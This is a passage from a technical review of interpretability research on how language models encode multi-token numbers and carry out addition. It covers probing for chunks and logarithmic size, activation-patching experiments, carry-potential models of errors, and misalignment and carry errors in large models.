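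The correct answer for the second-to-last chunk is 172 in all three cases, so a probe can be right every time even if the model has not computed how much 172 contributes to the number. The chunks together determine that amount, but the experiment does not show whether the model computes it.

A probe for the thousands digit could test this. In all three numbers, the thousands digit comes from 172, but it is a different digit of 172 each time. If a probe with a single set of directions could read the thousands digit across numbers of all these lengths, the model must have lined up the chunks by place value. A probe that worked only when the last chunk had a fixed length would suggest that the model had only stored the chunks in order.

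### Whether the model uses the stored chunks

Štefánik and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems and identified layers after which a correct answer often became unreadable. Removing these layers one at a time reduced division errors by between 27% and 64%, which suggests that some layers can spoil an answer. They did not alter the stored chunks to see whether the model's output changed, so their results do not show whether the model reads 172 from the copy at 56 or from its original position.

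Information can also be present in a vector without affecting the next prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes hidden vectors as a functionally lossless copy of the user's input, but it also uses a measure of which parts of a vector matter for the next token. This measure, the Fisher information, is

F = average of g gᵀ, with g = the gradient of log p(next token) with respect to h

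The average is over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. A small change to the vector h changes the prediction considerably in directions where F is large. Measuring F along the directions that encode 172 and 483 at the last token would show whether the next prediction depends on them. This would not measure any effect on later positions, which can read the stored chunks through attention.

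In some models, a vector's contents do depend on what the model has to write next. Baeumel and colleagues probed the last-layer vector at the equals sign in their small addition models. It contained all three digits of the answer when the model had to write them as one token, but only the next digit when the model wrote them one at a time. In the second case, probes for the other two digits stayed near chance.

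In the news articles, however, the word after a long number rarely depends on the exact value of a middle chunk, so it is unclear why Llama brings the previous chunk forward so reliably. The chunk might help predict later text, or the model may copy information from the preceding token whether or not it is useful.

### Larger models and other tokenizers

Llama 3.2 1B is the smallest model in its family, so the limit of about three chunks may not apply to the others. A model with more layers has more opportunities to move information from distant chunks to the last token. The tokenizer also matters, because with one digit per token, the first digit of 48317256 is seven tokens before the last. Levy and Geva could read digits up to three tokens back in Mistral 7B with their probes, but they did not test longer numbers.

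The sinusoidal probe may also be unsuitable for some larger models. Kadlčík and colleagues found that it performed poorly on OLMo 2 32B, even on the starting vectors of single-token numbers, because that model does not arrange them in regular waves. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions of two numbers below 500 wrong, so if the probe failed to read earlier chunks in such a model, the model might still have stored them in another form.

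## Whether the last token also holds the number's overall size

The last token of a number may directly encode the number's overall size as a scalar, in addition to its digits or chunks. Several studies have found that linear probes can recover an approximate size from that token. But a number's length and first one or two digits determine its approximate size, so the probes may succeed even if the model hasn't combined all the digits.

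Most of these probes predict the logarithm of the number. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models' hidden vectors represent numbers along a compressed, roughly logarithmic line.

### Probing for the logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all receive one digit per token. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, with two numbers of equal length in each question. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the vector h at a number's last digit to predict

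log₂(number) ≈ w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the offset b.

The predictions correlated very strongly with the true logarithms in every layer. But no more than half of them were within 1% of the number in any layer, so the probes could not recover exact values. The single-circle probe that Levy and Geva tried could not recover them either.

The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers differed so much in length. Measured in powers of ten, the logarithm has a variance of about 6.67 between lengths and only 0.065 among numbers of the same length, if all digits are equally likely. Length alone therefore explains

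6.67 ÷ (6.67 + 0.065) = 99%

of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.995.

In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe seems to have detected little more than a number's length in digits, since it gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. Every question began with the same words, so the position of the first number's last digit in the text was enough to reveal its length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the actual values closely, but by layer 30 they were noisier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

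A control experiment supports the second step. The researchers trained other probes to predict a random number of the same length that did not appear in the question. These probes could use only the length, and they made consistently larger errors. The vectors must therefore also contain some information about the digits.

The researchers also probed eight-digit numbers at each digit and could read the value up to that point, such as 483 at the third digit of 48317256. The share of predictions within 1% of the true value fell as the numbers grew longer, though less in Mistral than in Llama 2. The leading digits determine most of a number's size and are the furthest from its last token, so the decline may have the same cause as the poor recovery of distant chunks in Llama 3.2 1B. It may also come partly from the probe's training data, which can include all 90 two-digit values but only a tiny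 fraction of the eight-digit ones.

### Whether the model uses the size

Zhu and colleagues used patching to test whether Mistral 7B uses the information about a number's size held at its last digit. They ran the model on 5678 + 1234 and on 9999 + 1234, then copied the layer 8 vector at one digit of 9999 into the same position in the 5678 run.

| Digit position replaced | Model's answer | Sum with that answer |
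|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

Replacing the vector at 8 raised the answer by one. If the model took the first number's size from its last token, the answer should have changed to 11,233, the sum of 9999 and 1234. Probes could recover a value near 9,999 from the replacement vector, but the model used only the final digit from it. In some earlier layers, patching the last digit had a larger effect than expected from this pattern, and the researchers could not explain why.

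Their other intervention did change the model's answers through a size direction, but that direction was for the size of the answer, not of an input number. They trained a probe for the answer at the last token of the prompt, moved the vector along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19, and repeated this for each token the model wrote. The model then wrote a larger number than before in 73% of 1,000 questions, though this is a lenient criterion because any increase counts. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim for a particular input number, it worked less than 1% of the time.

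### One probe for two notations

A number's size does not depend on how it is written, so a model with a general code for size should encode the size of 570 and 5.7 × 10² similarly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested this on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026). They generated pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, and trained linear probes to predict each number's logarithm from the model's activations at its last token.

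The main result comes from layer 31 of Mistral 7B, at the end of the model. A single probe there estimated numbers in both decimal and scientific notation with a typical error of about 2.3%, but the error was 19.06% on numbers from scientific papers. Mistral has one token per digit, so the probe read 580 from its last digit, 0, and 5.7 × 10² from its exponent, 2. In scientific notation, the last token therefore gives the order of magnitude by itself, and only the leading digits have to come from earlier tokens.

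The probe worked on both notations only when it was trained on both. A probe trained on ordinary notation reached an R² (the share of variation explained) of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary notation. In these data, too, length alone would explain about 99% of the variation, so the transferred probes could not reliably read even the order of magnitude. The successful probe may have combined two separate codes instead of finding one that both notations share.

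Yuchi and colleagues then asked the models which number in each pair was larger. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, although a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. The low scores don't show that the models lacked information about size, because the errors may have had other causes. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, and more examples improved their answers on mixed pairs.

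The probe could also reach its high accuracy from only a rough size. If two random numbers have the same length, their first digits differ eight times out of nine. Comparing the first digits, and guessing when they match, identifies the larger number 94.4% of the time. Comparing the first two digits raises this to 99.4%.

Training results also cast doubt on the role of the size code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the models' answers to 91.6%, and adding training that made their vectors support the comparison probe raised it to 94.8%. Training the vectors to support the size probe did not help, possibly because that probe was already accurate. Across the seven models, the quality of size probes in the first three layers predicted how well a model answered, though those probes were much less accurate than later ones. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the accurate size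 code near the end of the model forms too late to help with the comparison.

### How many digits a 2.3% error requires

The error that Yuchi and colleagues report is a median:

relative error = 2^m − 1, where m = median of |prediction − log₂(number)|

Half of the estimates are therefore within 2.3% of the true value, and half are further away. To work out how many digits this accuracy requires, we can shift a number's decimal point to get a value x between 1 and 10, and assume that all such values are equally likely. Knowing the number's length and first digit narrows x to an interval of width w = 1, for example from 4 to 5. Knowing the second digit as well reduces the width to 0.1.

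The best guess is close to the middle of the interval. The values within a relative error t of a guess g cover a stretch of about 2tg, and the guesses average 5.5. Half of all numbers are within that error when

2t × 5.5 = w ÷ 2, so t = w ÷ 22

The mean error is larger because a number that begins with 1 can be far from the guess in relative terms. The average distance from the middle of the interval is w/4, and the average of 1/x between 1 and 10 is 0.256, so the mean error is about 0.064 × w, or 6.4% for one known digit and 0.64% for two. The table gives the median, for comparison with the 2.3%, and the share of guesses within 1%, the measure Zhu and colleagues used. When only the length is known, the interval is too wide for the formula to work, so that row comes from a direct calculation.

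| Known about the number | Median error | Guesses within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58% | 1% |
| Length and first digit | 4.5% | 11% |
| Length, first digit and whether the second is 5 or more | 2.3% | 22% |
| Length and first two digits | 0.45% | 82% |

An error of 2.3% therefore requires the length, the first digit and roughly the second. For 48,317,256, that error gives a range of about 47.2 to 49.4 million, which provides almost no information about the last six digits. Zhu and colleagues found that fewer than half of the predictions were within 1%, which is also less precise than two full digits.

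Even to hold a number's overall size at the last token, the model has to combine information from earlier tokens. With one digit per token, the first digit of a nine-digit number is eight tokens before the last. But half of the numbers in the 2.3% result had five digits or fewer, so the median error could be this low even if the estimates for longer numbers were much worse. However, Yuchi and colleagues found that ranking two numbers by their estimated sizes did not become less accurate as the numbers grew longer.

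The same ranking test suggests that the low error depends on the exact format. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, ranking them by their estimated sizes was no better than chance. With typical errors of 2.3%, the method should have ranked most of these pairs correctly. The ranking test used numbers with up to four decimal places, while the 2.3% came from whole numbers and the same numbers in scientific notation. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the low error to overfitting to very specific prompts.

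The 19% error on scientific papers falls between the first two rows of the table, although digits in real papers are not uniformly distributed. The probe explained only about half of the variation in the papers' numbers. The researchers suggest that the model may encode numbers with different roles in a text along different directions in the vector, which a single linear probe cannot capture.

### Jumps between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100

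Models' vectors change abruptly when a number gains a digit, as well as gradually with its size. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the vectors for numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130 in six models. The vectors for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. If the vectors depended only on the numbers' logarithms, this gap would have been similar to the ones around it. There was no such jump at 15. After allowing for the numbers' logarithms, whether two numbers lay on opposite sides of 10 explained an additional 5% to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the model. The effect at 100 was larger.

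In most of these models, longer numbers also have more tokens, which could cause the jumps. But Llama 3 also showed the jumps, even though it has single tokens for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Its input doesn't include the characters inside a token, so it must have learned from its training text to group numbers by length. A size probe trained on numbers of many lengths can use this grouping to reach a high correlation, even if it can't detect differences in size within a group.

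In a companion study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Cacioli tried to separate the two influences, using vectors from the last token of each number. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and digit count explained 8% to 15%, so length is not the whole explanation. But the 26 test numbers were mostly round, such as 30, 200 and 700. Except for two pairs (10 and 15, 100 and 150), each had a unique combination of length and first digit. The experiment can therefore hardly distinguish a vector that encodes overall size from one that stores only length and first digit.

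The companion study also found little sign that models use the size direction in the layer where it is clearest. Cacioli moved vectors in Llama 3 8B along this direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the model's preference about four times as much as moving the vectors in random directions, but the change averaged only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was strongest, the effect was barely larger than for random directions.

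### Rough size and exact digits in one vector

A single vector can hold both a number's exact digits and its overall size, as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to small numbers illustrates. In separate experiments on Mistral 7B, Levy and Geva recovered individual digits from the last number token, and Yuchi and colleagues recovered approximate sizes from it. Štefánik and colleagues also recovered exact chunks from the last token in Llama 3.2 1B, so recovering a rough size does not mean that the exact digits are gone.

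It is harder to tell whether the last token's vector encodes the size separately or the probe computes it from the digits. Suppose a vector stored the length and every digit exactly, each in its own part. A linear probe could then estimate the logarithm by adding one amount for the length and one for each digit. The estimate would be imperfect because changing the second digit from 0 to 5 increases 10 by 50% but 90 by only 6%, while the probe has to add the same amount in both cases. With uniformly distributed digits, the probe's median error would be about 2%, close to the 2.3% for Mistral. An error of that size is therefore expected from either a rough scalar code or exact digits read by a linear probe.

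If the representation holds all the digits, a probe with a hidden layer should do better than a linear one, because it could correct for the interaction between digits. Zhu and colleagues tried a two-layer probe and found no clear advantage. This counts somewhat against the idea that their linear probes were reading exact digits, but 7,200 training questions may have been too few for the larger probe to learn the correction.

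*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) looked for size and digits in the same vectors, using one linear probe for the logarithmic distance between two numbers and another for how many digits must change to turn one into the other.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) separates them more strictly. It divides a 22-dimensional part of a model's vectors into nine dimensions that contain all of that part's direct influence on which digit the model writes and thirteen that have none. The thirteen alone were enough to identify the correct value among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Information about a number's value can therefore exist apart from the directions that produce its digits. But the experiment used only 20 candidates, so it does not show that a model holds this information for a number like 48317256, whose size it would have to assemble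 from several tokens.

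## Calculating one chunk at a time without a complete number

A model may be able to add long numbers without holding either of them in a single vector. It writes its answer one token at a time, so each step needs only some of the digits, as when people add on paper one column at a time. Several studies suggest that models largely work this way. Most of them examine addition, and they look at the position where a model writes its answer, not at the positions of the input numbers.

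### The digits that each step requires

When a model with one digit per token calculates 48,317,256 + 21,460,312 = 69,777,568, it needs the 4 and the 2 to write the first digit of the answer, and it has to determine whether the next column produces a carry. That column adds up to 9 (8 + 1), so it would pass on a carry from the column after it, but 3 + 4 produces none. The other ten digits don't affect the first digit. For the last digit, the model needs only the 6 and the 2.

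If r is the sum of the digits in a column and c is the carry from the right, then

answer digit = last digit of (r + c)

carry to the left = (r + c) ÷ 10, rounded down

The model writes the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it needs the columns it has not yet reached only to work out the carry.

Llama 3 could do the same with chunks. It splits the two numbers into 483|172|56 and 214|603|12, and the answer into 697|775|68. Each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two chunks in the same position, plus any carry. The model doesn't need to represent 483 as 48.3 million, as long as it pairs 483 with 214. This works because both numbers and the answer have eight digits. In 48,317,256 + 317,256, the second number splits into 317|256, and adding its first chunk to 483 would give a meaningless result.

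### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested how much of the answer a model has worked out by the time it writes the first digit. They gave Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 147 + 255. They trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from every layer at the last token of the prompt.

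Mistral and Gemma use one token per digit, so the first token of a three-digit answer contains only the hundreds digit. At that point, probes identify the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. They identify the units digit correctly less than 24% of the time in every layer, compared with about 10% by chance. In Llama 3, which writes the whole answer as one token, the probes identify all three digits well.

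The vector could still contain the units digits of the inputs, even though the probe scored low on the units digit of the sum. For 147 + 255, the vector could contain the 7 and the 5 even if the probe could not find the 2, because a linear probe cannot add two digits and drop the ten. The low score does suggest that Mistral and Gemma don't calculate the units digit of the sum until they are about to output it.

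Baeumel and colleagues propose that models estimate the carry from the next column alone. If t is the digit sum of that column and m is the largest carry that could reach it, the carry must be one of two values:

t ÷ 10, rounded down, or (t + m) ÷ 10, rounded down

When two numbers are added, the carry from the ones into the tens is either 0 or 1. If both possibilities lead to the same carry into the hundreds, the model can work out that carry without adding the ones. Otherwise it has to guess. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry into the hundreds is 1 either way and the first digit of the answer is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

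The researchers calculated that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%.

Their more specific test used sets of 100 sums with different carries. Baeumel and colleagues reported these results in a later version of the paper, with Gemma 2 in place of the original Gemma:

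| Example | What happens in the tens column | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | Less than 9, no carry anywhere | 99% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | Less than 9, receives a carry | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | More than 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | Exactly 9, receives a carry | 77% | 94% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | Exactly 9, receives no carry | 71% | 80% |

The percentages are for complete answers. The models made more errors where the rule predicts them, but they were more accurate than a strict one-digit limit would allow. A model that uses only the next column cannot distinguish the sums in the last two rows. If it predicted a carry in 77% of them, it would be right 77% of the time in one set and 23% in the other, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 174%. Both models must therefore use some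 information from the units column, even if not reliably.

The next column says less about the carry when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as large as 3, and the rule gives only a guess in 30% of cases if the digits are random. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the ones. As more numbers were added, the accuracy of the first digit fell about as the rule predicts, but somewhat faster than predicted with eight or more numbers.

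Baeumel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on six-digit numbers, which it receives as two chunks. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the model has to write 223 before 016. It often got the thousands digit wrong in sums like this one, where a carry from the tens passes through a hundreds column that adds up to 9. It did much better on sums such as 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds column produces the carry itself. Llama 3 70B behaved the same way.

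If Llama added the second chunks exactly before writing the first, both types of sum should be equally easy. But the harder sums also only just produce a carry. The second chunks add up to 1,016 in the harder example and 1,156 in the easier one. A model that estimated the size of each chunk imprecisely would make errors on the same sums.

The transformer architecture does not impose the short lookahead. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small models from scratch that added and subtracted with 99.999% accuracy. The models used circuits that pass carries along several columns.

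### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

If a model calculates each digit separately, changing the calculation for one digit should not affect the others. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which receive every three-digit number as one token.

The researchers first looked for neurons in the MLPs that respond to one digit place. For example, the sums 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both contain 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to these two sums, and differently to sums with other units digits, gets a high score for the units column. They grouped the high-scoring neurons into circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The three circuits were largely distinct, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the neurons in each layer they examined belonged to at least one.

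They then copied the activity of one group of neurons from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the activity of the units neurons is copied from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 573. The table gives the share of additions in which the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number. None of these sums involved a carry.

| Model | Units replaced | Tens replaced | Hundreds replaced |
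|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

This is better evidence that the model handles digits separately than a successful probe, because the model wrote a number that neither sum would have produced. But the separation is incomplete. Replacing the units neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer in which both the tens and the units changed.

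The circuits in Llama 3 8B mostly did not include the carry. Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 with the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but leaves out the carry, rose more than that of 582, which includes it.

By contrast, in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, the circuit for the hundreds digit contained most of the neurons in each layer and continued to the end of the model. The tens circuit was large only in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units circuit. In later work on lookahead, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the tens circuit in 347 + 231 with the one from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability that the model would write 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. When it writes the hundreds digit, Gemma therefore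 uses the tens to determine whether there is a carry.

These experiments start after attention has brought information about both numbers to the last token of the prompt, which happens at about layer 28 in Gemma. They show that the model then works on separate digits, but not where attention got them. Attention could have read the 3, 4 and 7 from their own tokens or from a combined representation at the 7. This ambiguity doesn't exist in Llama and OLMo, because each number was a single token.

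### The carry as an estimated quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry on a continuous scale and then rounds it down. They studied Qwen3 4B, which has one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they define the carry potential, Φ, as a sum over the lower places:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

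Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the calculation is:

| Place | Digit sum | Φ | Carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 | 1 | 6 |
| Tens | 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 | 1.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Units | 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise with a standard deviation σ. If d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

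P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the correct whole number, and the second covers estimates that reach the next one.

The researchers estimated σ = 0.05 for Qwen3 4B. At that value, the carry in the example is almost never wrong, because 1.51 is about ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number. In 123 + 392 + 184 = 699, however, Φ at the hundreds is 1.99. The model's estimate would reach 2 about 42% of the time, and the model would then write 7 instead of 6. Such an error changes one digit by one, so it could also explain the errors of exactly 10 or 100 that Levy and Geva found in shorter sums.

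The measured errors followed this pattern. They were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. In a test set, 657 of the 705 errors at the fifth digit were off by one. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern. The noise in Qwen3 4B grew quickly as the count of numbers increased, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

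The same account can explain why Mistral did better than a one-digit lookahead allows. In 246 + 155, Φ at the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, and in 256 + 142 it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. A noisy estimate of Φ would often, but not always, fall on the correct side of 1. With σ = 0.05 and random units digits, the first digit would be right about 69% of the time in sums like 246 + 155 and 76% in sums like 256 + 142. Mistral's scores of 77% and 71% are roughly similar, although this value of σ comes from a different model and a harder task.

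### Whether the carry potential is a combined number

Φ combines digits from several places and weights each by its place value, much as a scalar value representation would, so a model that estimates Φ has combined at least some of the digits. At the hundreds place in 123 + 392 + 136, Φ is the sum of the three numbers without their first digits, divided by 100, or (23 + 92 + 36) / 100 = 1.51. The decimals, 51, are also the last two digits of the answer, 651.

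Φ combines only the digits to the right of the current column in all three numbers, and it changes at every step, so it is not the value of any number in the question. The model could calculate it by adding up each column first, without working out 23, 92 or 36 separately.

The noise also limits how many columns can matter. Increasing the digit sum of the next column by one changes Φ by 0.1, or two standard deviations at σ = 0.05. The same increase in the column after that changes Φ by a fifth of a standard deviation. With three numbers, all the remaining columns together contribute at most 0.03. An estimate from the next two columns would therefore produce nearly the same errors as an estimate from all the later columns. Including the current column, the model would need only about nine of the thirty digits at each step.

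This also fits the probe results for Mistral and Gemma. An estimate of Φ with σ = 0.05 would give the next digit of the answer about 61% of the time, but the digit after that no more often than chance. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, the probes found more information about the tens digit than about the units digit.

Wen and colleagues' layer-by-layer probes suggest that the model forms these values when it writes the answer. At the position where Qwen3 4B writes a digit, the probes recovered little about the column's digit sum until layer 24 of 36, where their accuracy rose abruptly. The estimate of Φ improved at the same layer. Information about the carry appeared first in attention outputs and then in MLP outputs, which is consistent with attention bringing it from other positions.

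*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a similar arrangement in a small model trained to multiply, which wrote a space before each digit of its answers. The model encoded the incoming carry for each digit at the space just before it.

It is less certain that Qwen3 4B uses a continuous Φ. In the last layer, probes read the ones digit of the column's sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%, but a probe trained on Φ gave the right carry only 92.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues also pushed vectors in the direction from the average position for "answer 4, carry 1" to the one for "answer 5, carry 2". The model's answer changed after a smaller push in cases close to the threshold than in cases far from it. However, the two average positions differ in the answer as well as the carry, so the push would favour 5 over 4 even if the model had no continuous code for the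 carry.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly that the model usually adds the current column correctly and makes most of its errors in the carry from lower columns. They calculated each digit from two probes, one for the column's digit sum and one for Φ, and replaced the model's digit when it differed from the calculated one. This gave 86.7% correct digits. Using the true carry instead of the Φ probe raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true digit sum instead of the digit-sum probe raised it only to 90.5%.

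The account does not extend easily to multiplication, where each column adds up several products. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) applied the formula to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5 2B, and it fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate did. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A carry that was off by one would have given the digit the opposite parity.

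### Misaligned numbers and missed carries in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in the mistakes of some of the best models available in 2025. They asked each model to add 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, writing only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did.

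Most of the wrong answers came from two types of mistake. In a close carry error, the model carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. These are the columns for which Φ is close to a whole number. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, the correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. An answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned, because 5,555,550 + 123,456 is 5,679,006. To avoid chance matches, Bie and colleagues required at least the first six digits to agree with a shifted sum.

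| Model | Digits per token | Errors of these two types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

The researchers inferred the token sizes for Claude and Gemini from the companies' token counts for numbers of different lengths. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers.

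The shift was usually the size of one token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits.

These errors would be expected if the model pairs up tokens and sometimes picks the neighbour of the right one. They are harder to explain if the model adds two complete numbers, because a shift of three digits makes one number a thousand times too large. A model that used even a rough size for each number should rarely make such a mistake. However, the misalignment could also occur earlier, if the model gave a chunk the wrong place value while assembling the number.

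Errors at close carries also appeared to be independent of one another. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability p, it should get n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with 15 close carries by counting how many a model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. This suggests that the models do a new calculation at each step, with its own chance of failing, although several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

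These errors are limited evidence about ordinary numbers because the tested numbers are so long. A 60-digit number has twenty chunks, far more than the three or so that Štefánik and colleagues could read accurately from the last token in Llama 3.2 1B. A model that combines the chunks of a short number into one representation might still have to add 60-digit numbers piece by piece. Some of the tested models can also work through intermediate steps before answering, and their mistakes may come from those steps.

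### Separate calculation and combined input

A model that calculates digit by digit may still combine the tokens of each input number into one representation. The vector at the last token of 48317256 may contain all eight digits, as the probes suggest, even if the model computes each digit of a sum from only a few of them. Attention could even read those few digits from that vector, one at a time. The experiments on writing the answer cannot show whether it does, because they examine the digits only after attention has retrieved them.

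The patching experiment by Zhu, Dai and Sui is more direct evidence, and it counts against the idea that the model reads the whole number from a single token. Mistral took only the units digit of 5678 from the number's last token, and the other digits mainly from their own tokens. At least in that model, addition appears to make little use of the combined information that probes find at the last number token. No published study appears to have run the same test on the chunks of a long number in Llama 3.

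A model that reads each digit from its own token still has to match digits that have the same place value. In 48,317,256 + 317,256, it must add the 3 that starts the second number to the 3 in the first number, not to the 4. The token for that starting 3 cannot supply its place value, which depends on the number's length, because the length is available only at the number's last token or later. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by using numbers of equal length, where a model can line up the digits by counting from the left.

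The last token of a number could therefore matter for addition even if the model never reads the digits from it. It could supply the number's length, which determines the place of each digit, while attention reads the digits from their own tokens. The model would then have combined enough information to align the two numbers without representing either as a complete value. If the length information were slightly wrong, the model would make misalignment errors.

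## Why combining the tokens makes the arithmetic hard to locate

Researchers usually use activation patching to find where a model adds two numbers. If each number takes up several tokens, some patches will change the answer because they interfere with how the model combines those tokens, and others because they interfere with the addition. Most patching studies of arithmetic avoid this ambiguity by using only numbers that fit in one token.

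### How researchers trace a sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were among the first to use patching on arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and gave it pairs of questions with the same operation but different numbers. They patched the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time, at one position, and measured the effect as

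effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) ÷ P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) ÷ P*(r′)]

Here r is the answer to the question the output came from, r′ is the answer to the other question, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the change. If the change doubles the probability of r and halves that of r′, the effect is 1.

The effect was large in the first layer's MLP at the two numbers, in the attention of layers 11 to 18 at the last token of the question, and in the MLPs around layer 20 at that token. The researchers then used pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention layers mattered about as much as before, but the later MLPs at the last token accounted for only 4.4% of the total MLP effect, down from 40.2%. Attention therefore seems to carry the numbers to the end of the question, where the MLPs compute the answer.

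*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar route in Llama 3 8B and identified the attention heads involved. In a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a head in layer 16 copies information about the first number to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. A probe at the equals sign can read the answer accurately from layer 16 onward. The paper attributes the calculation to MLP neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180.

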